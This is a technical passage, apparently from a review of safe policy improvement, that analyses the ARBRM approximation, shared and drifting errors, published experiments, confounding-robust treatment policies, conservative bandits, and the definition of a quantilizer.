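Averaging no longer helps if the planner can make a different choice in each state. Suppose the baseline's path leads to one of 100 states with four records each, and its action there gives a reward of $+10$ with probability 0.6 and $-10$ otherwise, so it is worth 2. Each state also has an exit with a known value of exactly 0. In about 18 of the 100 states, the data show at most one success in four, so ARBRM estimates the baseline's action at $-5$ or $-10$ and takes the exit. Each exit loses a true value of 2, so the true return falls from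 2 to about 1.64, while ARBRM's estimated gain is about 1.0. In the earlier case, ARBRM did worse than the baseline in 18% of datasets. Here it does worse in almost all of them, because a dataset covering 100 states almost always includes some with misleadingly poor results.

Restoring the errors makes this case worse. The baseline's action would get a worst-case value of $-10$ in each of the 100 states, so the planner would always take the exit and earn 0. Restoring them is a good idea only in states that the baseline rarely visits, even when visits to all of those states are added together.

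A more reliable remedy is to limit where the new policy may depart from the baseline. The method in *Decision-Point Guided Safe Policy Improvement* allows a departure only if the state-action pair appears in the data at least a set number of times, and it follows the baseline everywhere else. It would keep the baseline in both of the harmful cases above. It also models the transition from one frequently visited state to the next as a single step, so it can use the average outcome of a forest without a precise estimate for each state in it.

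### Errors common to all actions

Deleting the error only for the baseline's action makes no sense when the alternatives share that error. Suppose an operator buys a unit of energy today and sells it tomorrow, when the price will be 1 higher or 1 lower. The baseline buys from a dealer who charges a fee of 0.2, and the alternative buys from one who charges 0.1. The choice of dealer doesn't affect the price, so the alternative is better by exactly 0.1.

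Suppose the chance of a price rise, estimated from either dealer's records, is 0.7. The baseline is then worth 0.2 and the alternative 0.3. ARBRM treats the 0.7 as exact for the baseline's dealer but allows a lower chance for the alternative's cheaper dealer, as if the price depended on which dealer the operator used. An error of $e$ lowers the alternative's value by $e$, so ARBRM switches only when $e$ is below 0.1. With three states, two actions and $\delta=0.05$, getting $e$ that low takes about 1,370 trials.

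This bias favours the baseline, so the operator misses an improvement, but the policy doesn't become unsafe. When the uncertainty set is rectangular, the exact objective has an even stronger bias towards the baseline, because it also allows a higher chance of a rise for the baseline's dealer.

An example from Grand-Clément shows the inconsistency even more clearly. One action leads to a good state with probability $p$ and otherwise to a bad one, and a second action has these probabilities reversed. Suppose the baseline takes the first action, and the planner estimates from 950 records that $p$ is 0.3. The planner can then infer that the second action reaches the good state with probability 0.7, without ever trying it. But ARBRM assigns the second action an error of 2 because the data contain no trials of it, and so keeps the baseline.

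A planner can avoid this by choosing an *s*-rectangular uncertainty set, an intermediate case that links actions within a state but not across states. *Robust Deterministic Policies for Markov Decision Processes under Budgeted Uncertainty* (2024) notes that computing the best worst-case policy for such a set still takes polynomial time, although the policy may have to be randomised. But a battery operator faces the same price process at every level of charge, and an *s*-rectangular set can't express that.

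Pooling the records can link states as well as actions. The method in *Data-Efficient Safe Policy Improvement Using Parametric Structure* requires the planner to know which state-action pairs share the same unknown probabilities. It then counts their records together,

$$\hat P(y\mid x,a)=\frac{\text{number of matching transitions at all pairs in the group}}{\text{number of records of all pairs in the group}}.$$

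For example, a robot on a slippery floor may have the same chance of slipping on every square, so a slip on one square is evidence about all the others. In the example with $p$ and $1-p$, pooling treats reaching the good state with the first action and reaching the bad state with the second as the same event. In the paper's experiments, pooling combined with methods that remove clearly inferior actions reduced the data needed by several orders of magnitude. Pooling applies only when the complete sets of probabilities match, so two pairs that have one probability in common but differ in the rest are kept separate.

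The benefit is largest when the actions don't influence the unknown process. Petrik and colleagues note that in their battery problem, the uncertainty concerns ten price states, not all 1,000 state-action pairs. If 10,000 records cover the states evenly, there are 1,000 records for each price state, compared with ten for each pair.

Theoretical work on learning over repeated rounds supports this approach. Maran, Salaorni and Restelli (2026), in *Learning in Markov Decision Processes with Exogenous Dynamics*, show that the leading terms of the learning cost depend only on the size of the part of the state that actions can't influence, and that no method can avoid this dependence. Liang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Is Pure Exploitation Sufficient in Exogenous MDPs with Linear Function Approximation?*, analyse a planner that repeatedly estimates the outside process and then acts as if the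 estimate were exact. After $K$ rounds of $H$ steps, with $m$ states in the outside process, its total loss compared with the best policy is at most of the order of

$$H^2\,m\,\sqrt K,$$

ignoring logarithmic factors. The loss per round therefore goes to zero without any deliberate exploration, and the number of actions doesn't enter the bound.

This planner uses nominal planning. ARBRM also becomes nominal planning if it deletes a shared error consistently for every action and nothing else is uncertain. Nominal planning is much less dangerous here than in the company's case, because no alternative has its own small sample that could make it look good by luck. However, Liang and colleagues show that the result fails if the rewards or the effects of the actions are unknown. The result also concerns losses over many rounds and doesn't guarantee that a policy computed from one dataset is at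 least as good as the baseline.

A shared error can still favour the wrong policy if the policies depend on it to different degrees. For example, overestimating the chance of a price rise makes buying two units of energy instead of one look better than it is. The planner should keep the shared error in the comparison and use the same value of the unknown probability for both policies. If that probability is the only unknown, the planner can compute the gain for every plausible value. In the dealer example, the gain is always 0.1.

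### An environment that has changed

Many records give an accurate estimate of how the system behaved during data collection. If the system has changed since then, the estimate can be precise but wrong. The error function doesn't account for such changes, so the true model may lie outside even the full uncertainty set.

The timing of the trials alone can cause harm. Suppose that in one of the company's states, the baseline's action has a 0.8 chance of a sale in the strong season and 0.4 in the weak one. An alternative is worse in both seasons, with chances of 0.75 and 0.35. The company collects baseline records all year but runs its 400 trials in the strong season, so the estimated chance of a sale is 0.6 for the baseline's action and 0.75 for the alternative. With an error of 0.26, the alternative's worst case is 0.62, still above 0.6, so ARBRM switches to it. Keeping the error on the baseline's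 action would only delay the switch, because with 1,000 trials the exact objective would also favor the alternative.

Most of this seasonal change affects both actions equally, so it would cancel in a comparison within the same season. To get one, the company can spread the trials evenly over the year or compare them only with baseline records from the same weeks.

For gradual change, a planner can add a term to the error function. If the transition probabilities of a pair change by at most $d$ per month in $\ell_1$ distance, and the records are $T$ months old on average, the estimate can be off by $Td$ in addition to the sampling error. With 10,000 visits to a state, the sampling error of the baseline pair was about 0.05. If the probabilities can change by 0.01 a month and the records are a year old on average, the extra term is 0.12. Collecting more data over the same period doesn't reduce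 this term, so having plenty of data doesn't justify ignoring it, but ARBRM would drop it along with the sampling error.

The planner can also give old records less weight. *Characterizing Replay Retention Under Dynamics Shift in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) considers a quantity that has shifted by $M$ since the collection of $n_o$ old records. If each record has noise variance $\sigma^2$, minimising the expected squared error gives each old record a weight of

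$$\frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma^2+n_oM^2}$$

relative to a new one. For a chance of a sale near one half, $\sigma^2$ is about 0.25. If this chance has shifted by 0.1, then 900 old records are worth only about 24 new ones, and no number of old records is worth more than 25. In practice the planner doesn't know $M$ and has to estimate it. A baseline pair usually has enough data for this: with 490 records from each half of the collection period, a shift of 0.1 would be about three standard errors. The six or seven records of an alternative are too few to reveal such a change.

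Chandak, Jordan and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Safe Policy Improvement for Non-Stationary MDPs*, want the new policy to be at least as good as the existing one at a set time in the future, with high probability. They first prove that if the transition probabilities change by at most $\epsilon_P$ between consecutive episodes (complete runs of the process), the return of any policy changes by at most $\epsilon_P$ times the large factor in front of the shortfall bound, not counting the effect of changes in the rewards. They consider this bound too large to be useful and assume instead that each policy's return follows a smooth trend.

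The SPIN algorithm estimates the returns the existing policy and a candidate policy would have had in each past episode. It fits a trend to each series of estimates, forecasts both returns with confidence intervals, and applies the standard test to the two forecasts.

In one experiment, a simulated recommender system served a user whose interests changed with the seasons. The researchers compared SPIN with a similar algorithm that assumed no change. Both were designed to keep the rate of adopting a worse policy at or below 5%.

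| Speed of change | Worse policy adopted, assuming no change | Worse policy adopted, SPIN |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (none) | 0% | 0% |
| 1 | 19.8% | 4.7% |
| 2 | 15.3% | 6.4% |
| 3 | 11.9% | 6.6% |

The algorithm that assumed no change did worst when the change was slow. Fast change makes past results vary more, which widens the confidence intervals, so the algorithm keeps the existing policy more often. Slow change leaves the intervals narrow even though the forecast is wrong. SPIN is more cautious, so it improved less when nothing changed, by an average of 0.62 compared with 0.85 for the simpler algorithm.

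SPIN is hard to use with data from a deterministic baseline because the reweighting it relies on, described earlier for off-policy evaluation, needs every action to have a positive probability. The reweighting also works poorly at low exploration rates. SPIN further requires change to be smooth and independent of past actions. A sudden change would violate this requirement, and so would frequent discounts that taught the company's customers to wait for the next one. *Off-Policy Evaluation for Action-Dependent Non-Stationary Environments* (2023) addresses change caused by past actions, but its method gives a single estimate without a confidence interval, and the paper calls it irresponsible to use the method as it stands in safety-critical settings.

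Sometimes the system stays the same and only the measurements change, for example when a sensor drifts. *Forecasting in Offline Reinforcement Learning for Non-stationary Environments* (Ada, Martius and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that forecasts such shifts from past ones and combines the forecast with evidence from recent actions and their effects to recover the true state. The method assumes that the transition probabilities haven't changed, so it can't correct an outdated model of them.

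## How the approximation has been tested

We know from examples that ARBRM can fail, but we need experiments to find out how often. The direct evidence is two simulations by Petrik and colleagues, one of a website's customers and one of electricity trading with a battery. Both compare ARBRM with nominal planning and with a robust MDP that keeps the full errors. The customer simulation also compares it with RaMDP, which penalizes rarely tried actions.

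| | Customer grid | Battery trading |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertain part | All 144 state-action pairs | Changes between 10 price levels |
| Baseline | Best policy that ignores the row | Best policy for 3 price levels instead of 10 |
| Source of the data | Uniformly random actions | Price records, the same under any policy |
| Runs averaged | 40 | 5 |
| Samples (horizontal axis) | 0 to 3,000 | 1,000 to 5,500 |
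| Gain over the baseline (vertical axis) | −20% to 40% | −0.20% to 0.15%, as labelled |

### The customer grid

A customer's state is a cell in a grid of three rows and 12 columns. The column is the stage of the customer's interaction with the site, and it alone determines the reward. The row represents something like overall satisfaction. The rewards from the first column to the last are −1, 1, 2, 3, 2, 1, −1, −2, −3, 3, 4 and 5, so a company that moves customers one column at a time has to take them through three consecutive columns with negative rewards to reach the best ones.

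Two of the four actions move the customer one column to the left or right. They fail with probability 0.9 in the first row, 0.2 in the second and 0.3 in the third, and a failure sends the customer to a random column. The other two actions change the row and also send the customer to a random column. The baseline ignores the row, so it does not select actions to leave the first row, even though its moves nearly always fail there. A planner that accounts for the row can do better.

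Petrik and colleagues report that ARBRM reliably produced safe policies and, with few samples, did significantly better than the other three methods. Nominal planning could fall well below the baseline, and RaMDP could be extremely conservative. Chow and colleagues, the same three researchers, had found this ordering a year earlier on a benchmark of the same design, and had also described the robust method as much less conservative than the reward penalty. The agreement is reassuring but not an independent replication.

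The experiment sampled actions uniformly at random, so it did not test the argument that relies on plentiful baseline data. Its 3,000 samples were spread evenly, which gives each of the 144 pairs about 21 records, whether or not the baseline uses it. If the baseline policy had collected the same number of samples with a 5% exploration rate, each baseline pair would have 79 records and each alternative 1.4. The experiment therefore had about 15 times as much data on each alternative as such a log would.

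Random actions make the test harder in one way, because the errors ARBRM deleted were as large as the ones it kept. It still did well on average, which lends some support to the argument that errors on shared actions cancel. But random actions also reach states that the baseline avoids, which makes the test easier. A log from the baseline would have few records of those states, and ARBRM can mistake a lucky estimate for an improvement there.

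An experiment by Laroche and colleagues shows that the safety of nominal planning can depend on how the data were collected. On a 5-by-5 grid, they first collected data with a randomised baseline that took some actions very rarely. Nominal planning sometimes produced very bad policies even from large datasets, because it relied on estimates for state-action pairs with only one or two records. When they kept the same grid and baseline but collected the data with uniformly random actions, nominal planning became safe with 100 recorded runs through the grid. A method that looks safe on random data may therefore be unsafe on a company's own records.

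The size of the errors in the customer grid raises another question. With 36 states, four actions and $\delta=0.05$, the logarithm in the published error function is 32.9, so a pair with 21 records has an error of

$$\sqrt{\tfrac{2}{21}\cdot 32.9}\approx 1.77.$$

A pair needs 17 records before its error drops below the maximum of 2. If the data were spread evenly, every pair would reach 17 records after about 2,400 samples. Until then, ARBRM would value every alternative as if it led straight to the worst state. Since rewards in this problem don't depend on the action, ARBRM would return the baseline, with a gain of zero.

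Random actions do not visit all states equally often, so some pairs pass the threshold earlier. Even with 50 records, the error is 1.15, which means that 57% of the probability can move to the worst state in the worst case. Changing $\delta$ barely changes the error, because most of the logarithm comes from the number of states. The gains reported for small samples are therefore hard to explain with the published bound. A smaller error function would explain them, but then the true model would not be guaranteed to lie in the uncertainty set, and the safety theorems for the robust method and RaMDP would not apply to the versions in the experiment.

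### The battery

The operator's reward is the money from each trade minus a cost for wear, since the battery loses capacity with use. The discount factor is 0.9999. According to an earlier version of the paper by Petrik and colleagues, the baseline comes from solving the problem with the ten price levels merged into three, and low prices are more common in the data than high ones, so uncertainty about the next price varies a lot between states.

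ARBRM gave the best result in most cases. Petrik and colleagues say this is because it keeps the baseline policy at price levels with little data and improves on it at the others.

The size of the gain is unclear. The vertical axis is labelled in percent and ends at 0.15, which would make even the best gain about 0.15% and ARBRM's advantage a fraction of a percent. If the numbers are actually fractions, the axis runs from −20% to 15%, which is closer to the range in the customer grid. The text gives no figures that would show which reading is right. The results are averaged over only five runs.

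The battery data don't test the argument from plentiful baseline data either, because trades do not affect prices and so the exploration rate plays no role. ARBRM's success here probably comes from its bias towards the baseline when actions share an error. At a rarely seen price, this bias makes every departure from the baseline look worse, and staying with a sensible baseline is a good choice when little is known. This caution is useful, but it doesn't show that the deleted errors were small.

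The published conference reviews of the paper by Petrik and colleagues raise some of these points. One reviewer called the approximation reasonable when the data come mostly from the baseline with occasional exploration, a condition that neither experiment meets. Another doubted that the zero-error assumption was realistic for the energy market. A third asked why ARBRM should be better than a robust MDP without the safety test, given that neither has a guarantee. Comparing the two would isolate the effect of deleting the errors. The final version of the paper adds a sentence reporting that a robust MDP with no baseline performed about as well as nominal planning on the battery problem, but it reports no such comparison for the customer grid.

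Neither experiment has enough runs to establish safety. If a method never did worse than the baseline in 40 runs, its true failure rate could be as high as 7% at the 95% confidence level. With five runs, it could be as high as 45%. An average over runs is even less informative, because many small gains can offset a few large losses.

### ARBRM in later benchmarks

No later direct test of ARBRM has been found on any data, including data from a baseline with little exploration. Laroche and colleagues left it out of their 2019 benchmark for the three reasons given in the previous section. The first, that ARBRM reduces to nominal planning under their randomised baselines, does not apply to a deterministic baseline, and none of the three is a measurement of ARBRM's performance.

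The experiments did include a robust MDP and RaMDP, and results were reported for both even though their policies never passed the safety test. The robust MDP did worse than nominal planning. Its policy stayed in the middle of the grid, where the data were densest and the errors smallest, instead of heading for the goal. ARBRM would be less prone to this with a deterministic baseline that heads for the goal, because it puts no error on the baseline's own actions. This is a plausible advantage over the plain robust MDP, but nobody seems to have measured it.

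RaMDP now usually represents the 2016 paper in comparisons. *Safe Policy Improvement Approaches and their Limitations* describes RaMDP as the approximation that Petrik and colleagues derived because the exact problem is NP-hard, and it tests RaMDP but not ARBRM. The 2016 paper presents RaMDP as one way to approximate robust baseline regret, but describes it only in an appendix and recommends ARBRM.

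We can infer little about ARBRM from the results for RaMDP, for two reasons. RaMDP penalises all actions, including the baseline's, whereas ARBRM exempts the baseline's. The later benchmarks also use a much weaker penalty than the original. Laroche and colleagues replaced the theoretical penalty with $\kappa/\sqrt{N(x,a)}$ and searched for the best constant $\kappa$, which was 0.003 in their grid. At $\delta=0.05$, the 2016 formula would give a constant of about 134 for that grid, roughly 45,000 times as large. The factor is still more than 2,000 after accounting for the fact that no return in that grid exceeds 1.

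The right constant is also hard to guess in advance. At 0.004 or more, RaMDP behaved like the overcautious robust MDP, and at 0.002 or less it behaved like nominal planning. *Safe Policy Improvement Approaches and their Limitations* uses 0.05 on one benchmark and 2 on another. A planner with a single dataset and no simulator has no direct way to choose the constant.

Other papers mention ARBRM or its objective without adding evidence. *A Short Survey on Probabilistic Reinforcement Learning* (2019) summarises the zero-error assumption in one sentence. *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* starts from the requirement that a policy improve on the baseline under every plausible model, then presents SPIBB as the practical alternative, which copies the baseline where data is scarce.

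### An experiment that would settle the question

A decisive experiment would use a deterministic baseline and vary only the exploration rate, much as Laroche and colleagues varied only the source of their data. With four actions per state, rates of 1%, 5%, 20% and 75% would range from what a cautious company might allow to uniformly random actions.

The datasets would have to be much larger than in 2016. In the customer grid at 5% exploration, even if visits are spread evenly, the error of an alternative drops below 2 only after about 36,000 records in total and reaches 0.5 after about 570,000. Researchers could instead multiply the error function by a constant below 1, as long as they report the constant and don't claim the original guarantee.

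The most informative comparison would be between ARBRM and a second version that receives the true transition probabilities for all baseline pairs. This is easy in simulation, where the experimenter knows the true model. The second version has no error on the baseline pairs, so its policy is safe whenever the error function holds for the alternatives. If ordinary ARBRM produces policies worse than the baseline more often than the second version does on the same datasets, the errors it ignores are responsible.

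A further set of runs could separate the two arguments for ignoring those errors. The experimenter would fix the number of records for each alternative and vary the number for each baseline pair, say from 20 to 20,000. If ARBRM is unsafe at 20 and safe at 20,000, its safety depends on plentiful baseline data. If it is safe at 20, the errors must mostly cancel or be too small to change the decision. Some test problems should include a state that the baseline rarely visits but a known action can reach, since ARBRM is most vulnerable there.

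The comparison should also include nominal planning, the robust MDP without a safety test, and SPIBB. Any method can be safe by barely changing the baseline policy, so a fair comparison measures how much each one improves on that policy at the same failure rate.

Ten thousand datasets per setting, the number used in *Safe Policy Improvement Approaches and their Limitations*, would be enough to estimate a 5% failure rate with a standard error of about 0.2 percentage points. The results should include the share of runs that end below the baseline and the 1%-CVaR, the mean over the worst 1% of runs. Laroche and colleagues found that RaMDP had a very good average but some catastrophic runs on small datasets, and ARBRM's published averages could hide the same problem. With $\delta=0.05$, a reasonable standard for ARBRM would be to fall below the baseline in at most 5% of datasets at exploration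 rates of 1% and 5%, while gaining more than SPIBB at the same failure rate.

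## One-step decisions: what baseline data settles and what it leaves open

ARBRM treats the baseline as if the planner knew exactly how it performs. This is an approximation for a sequence of decisions, but ordinary records make it nearly true when each decision stands alone. A decision stands alone if the action affects only its own outcome and not which case comes next. For example, a doctor's choice of drug for one patient doesn't affect which patient comes next.

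### Why the mean recorded outcome is enough

Suppose doctors give a drug to half of a hospital's younger patients. Of those who get it, 80% recover, and of the others, 40% recover, so the recovery rate under current practice is 60%. The doctors may have favored patients who looked strong, and nobody recorded how strong a patient looked. This would be hidden confounding, in which an unrecorded factor influences both the choice of treatment and the outcome. It makes the gap between 80% and 40% a poor measure of the drug's effect, but it doesn't distort the 60%. If the same doctors keep treating the same kind of patients, they will act on the same impressions, and about 60% will recover.

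In symbols, let $Y(a)$ be the outcome a patient would have under action $a$, and let $A$ be the action the doctor took. The recorded outcome is $Y=Y(A)$, so the value of the baseline is

$$V(\pi_B)=\mathbb{E}[Y(A)]=\mathbb{E}[Y].$$

The planner needs no model and no assumption about how the doctors chose. With 10,000 patients and outcomes between 0 and 1, the standard error of the mean is at most 0.005.

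The argument holds only if the baseline is the practice that produced the records, including the judgement nobody wrote down. A guideline such as "give the drug to everyone" is a different policy, even if the hospital officially endorses it, and the mean outcome in the records doesn't measure its value.

### What more data cannot settle

To evaluate "give the drug to everyone", the planner has to know how many of the untreated patients would have recovered with the drug. If the drug does nothing and the doctors gave it to the stronger patients, 40% of the untreated would recover with or without it, and the policy's value is 60%. If the drug helps both groups equally, the value is 80%. If the doctors withheld the drug from patients it would have harmed, the value could be as low as 40%. All three possibilities produce the same records. Records from ten times as many patients would make the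 observed recovery rates of 80% and 40% more precise, but wouldn't help the planner tell the possibilities apart.

The obvious reading of observational data can get the direction of a treatment's effect wrong, as it did with hormone replacement therapy. *Confounding-Robust Policy Improvement* (Kallus and Zhou, 2018) recounts that an observational study found 40–50% less coronary heart disease among women who took the hormones. The parallel clinical trial had to stop its treatment arm early because heart disease was dangerously more common there. Prescriptions later fell by 80%.

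Without assumptions about the hidden factors, the records can't justify a change. The worst case for treating everyone counts each untreated patient as a failure, which gives a recovery rate of 40% here and can't exceed the rate under current practice. The worst case for treating nobody can't exceed that rate either. To improve on the baseline, a planner therefore has to assume something that the data can't confirm.

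### Limiting the influence of hidden factors

Kallus and Zhou limit how strongly the hidden factors can have influenced the choice of treatment. Suppose 50% of the patients with a given record were treated, so their overall odds of treatment are 1. The planner assumes that hidden factors multiply or divide these odds by at most $\Lambda$. At $\Lambda=1$ there is no hidden confounding. At $\Lambda=1.5$, the true chance of treatment for any one of these patients lies between 40% and 60%.

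This limits how much the treated and untreated patients can differ. Among the treated, 20% failed to recover. Had the untreated patients received the drug, at most $1.5\times20\%=30\%$ of them would have failed, so at least 70% would have recovered. Treating everyone would therefore give a recovery rate of at least $0.5\times0.8+0.5\times0.7=0.75$. By the same reasoning, at most 60% of the treated patients would have recovered without the drug, so treating nobody would give a recovery rate of at most 0.5. The drug therefore raises the recovery rate by at least 0.25, and a similar calculation gives an upper limit of 0.50.

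*Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding* derives such intervals in general and proves which policy has the largest worst-case gain over a given baseline $\pi_0$. If the effect for patients with record $x$ lies between $\tau^-(x)$ and $\tau^+(x)$, the best policy is

$$\pi(x)=\begin{cases}\text{treat} & \text{if } \tau^-(x)\ge0,\\ \pi_0(x) & \text{if } \tau^-(x)<0<\tau^+(x),\\ \text{do not treat} & \text{if } \tau^+(x)\le0.\end{cases}$$

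Treating a patient whom the baseline leaves untreated gains at least $\tau^-$, and withholding treatment from a patient whom the baseline treats gains at least $-\tau^+$. If the interval contains zero, neither change guarantees a gain, so the policy keeps the baseline's decision.

The table applies this rule to three groups of patients at $\Lambda=1.5$. In each group, the doctors treated half.

| Patients | Recovered with the drug | Recovered without it | Interval for the effect | Decision if the baseline treats nobody | Decision if the baseline treats everybody |
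|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Younger | 80% | 40% | 0.25 to 0.50 | Treat | Treat |
| Older | 40% | 80% | −0.50 to −0.25 | Do not treat | Do not treat |
| Middle-aged | 60% | 50% | −0.08 to 0.25 | Do not treat | Treat |

The baseline makes no difference to the decision for younger and older patients, but it entirely determines the decision for middle-aged patients, even though the data are the same in both columns. Kallus and Zhou point out that the choice of baseline matters in their method but not in the usual methods, which assume no hidden confounding.

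The hospital's real baseline is the doctors' own judgement rather than either of these fixed rules. *Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding* therefore adds a third option, which is to leave the decision to the doctors. The value of this option is the mean recorded outcome. For middle-aged patients that is 0.55, while treating everyone could be worth as little as 0.50 and treating nobody as little as 0.42, so the doctors should continue to decide. For younger patients, treating everyone is worth at least 0.75, compared with a recorded mean of 0.60, so it guarantees a gain of at least 0.15.

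Maximising the worst case without a baseline gives a different answer if the planner must choose between treating everyone and treating no one. It treats all middle-aged patients because their worst-case recovery rate is 0.50 with treatment and 0.42 without, although treating them all might lower their recovery rate. The difference disappears once current practice is one of the options, as in Proposition 7 of Petrik and colleagues, because current practice has the same value in every model that fits the records. Here that follows from the data, whereas ARBRM has to delete errors to achieve it.

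Choosing $\Lambda$ is the hard part. One approach is to leave out each recorded variable in turn and see how much the odds of treatment change, assuming that a hidden factor is probably no more influential than the recorded ones. In data on Head Start, an American preschool programme, this gave $\Lambda=3.6$, and family income was the most influential variable. In the example above, treating all younger patients is justified only up to $\Lambda=3$. At $\Lambda=3.6$, the interval for the effect runs from −0.08 to 0.62, and the rule keeps the baseline in all three groups.

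Real data can be just as inconclusive. *Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding* also examines a job-training experiment in which about 23% of the 9,223 applicants did not follow their assignment. Assuming no hidden confounding, the best policy trains nearly everyone. Once $\Lambda$ reaches 1.5, the policy with the best worst-case gain over the baseline of training nobody trains almost nobody, and the paper's calibration gives a higher $\Lambda$ of 2.5.

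Kallus and Zhou's own method uses weights instead of intervals. It reweights the records as off-policy evaluation does, but hidden factors make the chance of each treatment uncertain, so it lets the weights vary within the limits set by $\Lambda$. It looks for the policy with the largest worst-case improvement over the baseline. If the limits are right, this policy is no worse than the baseline, up to an error that shrinks as the data grow. In tests on partly simulated data based on the hormone studies, methods that ignored hidden confounding learned harmful policies, while Kallus and Zhou's could improve on the baseline for a variety of possible treatment effects.

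*Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding* criticises the method for using a loose bound on the improvement, which makes it keep the baseline more often than necessary. *Efficient and Sharp Off-Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding* (2025) also provides a tighter bound and extends it to improvement over a baseline. A tighter bound can justify departing from the baseline in more cases under the same assumption, but it doesn't make $\Lambda$ easier to choose.

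### A deterministic baseline without exploration

When a known rule makes every decision from recorded facts, hidden confounding is not a problem, but nobody has tried the other action on the same kind of case. *Safe Policy Learning through Extrapolation* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2021) studies such a rule, the Public Safety Assessment. The assessment turns nine facts about an arrested person, such as age and earlier convictions, into scores that help a judge decide on release before trial. One part adds up points and flags the person as at elevated risk of a new violent crime if the total is 4 or more. Two people with the same facts always get the same result, so the data contain no one with a total of 5 and no flag.

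The value of the current rule is again the mean recorded outcome. To estimate the value of any other rule, the planner has to extrapolate from one kind of case to another. Ben-Michael and colleagues consider all models of the outcome that match the records wherever the baseline chose the action and satisfy some further restriction elsewhere. They then choose the policy with the highest worst-case value over these models. If the true model is among them and the baseline is one of the candidate policies, the chosen policy is at least as good as the baseline.

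A simple restriction is that the success rate of each action changes gradually. Suppose cases have levels $0,1,2,\dots$, the recorded success rate at level $k$ is $m_k$, and the success rate of action $a$ changes by at most $\lambda_a$ from one level to the next. The worst-case success rate of action $a$ at level $j$ is then

$$L_a(j)=\max_{k:\,\pi_B(k)=a}\big(m_k-\lambda_a|k-j|\big).$$

Suppose the baseline acts only at level 10 and above, and 60% of cases at level 10 succeed. If the success rate with the action changes by at most one percentage point per level, acting at level 5 would succeed in at least 55% of cases. The planner also acts at level 5 if the recorded success rate there, without the action, is below 55%.

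In a numerical example of this kind, Ben-Michael and colleagues start from a baseline policy that acts only at level 10 and above, although acting is slightly better than not acting at every level. The safe policy acts at level 4 and above and improves the outcome by 2.5%, compared with 4.2% for the best policy. Below level 4, level 10 is too far away for its data to guarantee that acting helps.

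They also show how the restriction determines what the planner can learn. Suppose that two yes-or-no facts describe each case and the baseline acts only when both are true. Without a restriction, the planner can't improve on the baseline. If the effects of the two facts add up, the planner can use the three kinds of case where the baseline doesn't act to work out what would happen without the action in the fourth. For example, if the success rate is 0.50 when neither fact is true, and 0.60 and 0.65 when only one is, the predicted rate without the action when both are true is $0.60+0.65-0.50=0.75$. If the recorded rate with the action is only 0.70, the planner should stop acting in those cases. But the baseline never acts in the other three kinds of case, so the planner still can't tell whether the action would help there.

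Extrapolation lets the planner improve on the baseline without any exploration, but the guarantee depends on a restriction that nobody can check where the action was never tried. If the response to the action changes abruptly just below level 10, the bound is wrong, and more baseline data won't reveal the error.

Ben-Michael and colleagues applied the method to 1,891 cases from Dane County, Wisconsin, of which 109 led to a new violent crime. A field experiment had randomised whether the judge saw the scores, but not the scores themselves. When they gave a low enough weight to avoiding a new violent crime, the safe rule put more people in the lower-risk class. When they gave it a high weight, the safe rule matched the existing one. For the recommendation on cash bail, the data were too noisy to justify any change.

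### What it costs not to know the baseline's value

Long experience usually makes the baseline's value well known, but a new product or a changed market can leave it uncertain. Conservative bandits show how much this matters. A bandit problem is a series of one-step decisions in which the learner sees only the reward of the action it chose. Wu, Shariff and colleagues (2016), in *Conservative Bandits*, consider a company that wants to try alternatives to its default but can never afford to have lost more than a share $\alpha$ of the revenue that the default would have earned so far. If $\mu_0$ is the default's mean reward and $\mu_{I_s}$ the mean of the action chosen in round $s$, the company's budget after $t$ rounds is

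$$Z_t=\sum_{s=1}^{t}\mu_{I_s}-(1-\alpha)\,t\,\mu_0,$$

and it must never be negative. Each round with the default adds $\alpha\mu_0$, and the company can spend this on trials.

The simplest strategy plays the default until the budget covers all possible later losses, then learns freely. This multiplies the worst-case loss of unrestricted learning by about $1/(\alpha\mu_0)$, which is 20 for $\alpha=0.1$ and $\mu_0=0.5$. Wu and colleagues' Conservative UCB algorithm tries an alternative whenever a cautious estimate of the budget would stay at or above zero, and otherwise plays the default. With this algorithm, the restriction only adds a term to the loss, and they prove that no algorithm can avoid such a term.

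They first assume that the company knows $\mu_0$ and then drop the assumption, reporting that having to learn it is "not a great hindrance". A rearrangement of the budget helps to explain why. If the company has played the default $n_0$ times, then

$$Z_t=(\text{sum of the means of all trials})+\big(n_0-(1-\alpha)t\big)\mu_0.$$

With $\alpha=0.1$ and 100 rounds of the default, the company can run 11 trials if it knows only that rewards are not negative, because $100-0.9\times111$ is still positive. The value of $\mu_0$ doesn't matter, since it scales the revenue and the requirement equally.

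Not knowing $\mu_0$ forces the company to play more rounds of the default later, when it relies on evidence that the alternative is good. Suppose it has made 100 trials of an alternative that earns at least 0.4. If $\mu_0$ is known to be 0.5, the company needs 100 rounds of the default to keep the budget from going negative. If it knows only that $\mu_0$ is at most 0.6, it needs 234. In practice the difference is smaller, because every round of the default also improves the estimate of $\mu_0$.

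The calculation uses the same $\mu_0$ for the company's revenue and for the requirement, which is the idea behind robust baseline regret. A company that used the lowest plausible $\mu_0$ for its revenue and the highest for the requirement would be far more restricted. With a range of 0.4 to 0.6 and 100 rounds of the default, its budget before the first trial would be $100\times0.4-0.9\times101\times0.6\approx-14.5$, so it could not run any trials. *Reserve-Aware Contrast Certificates for Conservative Bandits with Uncertain Baselines* (2026) likewise writes each round's contribution as a single difference between the chosen action and the baseline, with the same unknown parameters in both. In its setting, historical records improve the estimates but do not add to the budget.

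We can learn little about the alternatives from the baseline's value, even when the same parameters determine all rewards. *Conservative Contextual Linear Bandits* (2016) notes that data from the baseline may give good estimates of those parameters only in the directions that the baseline's actions cover.

### Trusting only the baseline's average cost

Sometimes the planner's estimate of an action's value omits a harm that nobody knows how to measure. The planner may trust only that this harm is small on average under the baseline policy. Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety organisation, proposed a rule for such cases. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) describes it as a compromise between copying people and maximising estimated value.

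The rule, called a quantilizer, needs a baseline that chooses among many actions at random, with probabilities $\pi_B(a)$. It ranks the actions by estimated value, takes the best ones until they make up a fraction $q$ of the baseline's probability, and draws one of them in proportion to its baseline probability. If the last action would push the total above $q$, the rule counts only the part of that action's probability that fits. With $q=1$ it copies the baseline, and as $q$ approaches 0 it picks the action with the highest estimate among those the baseline might take.

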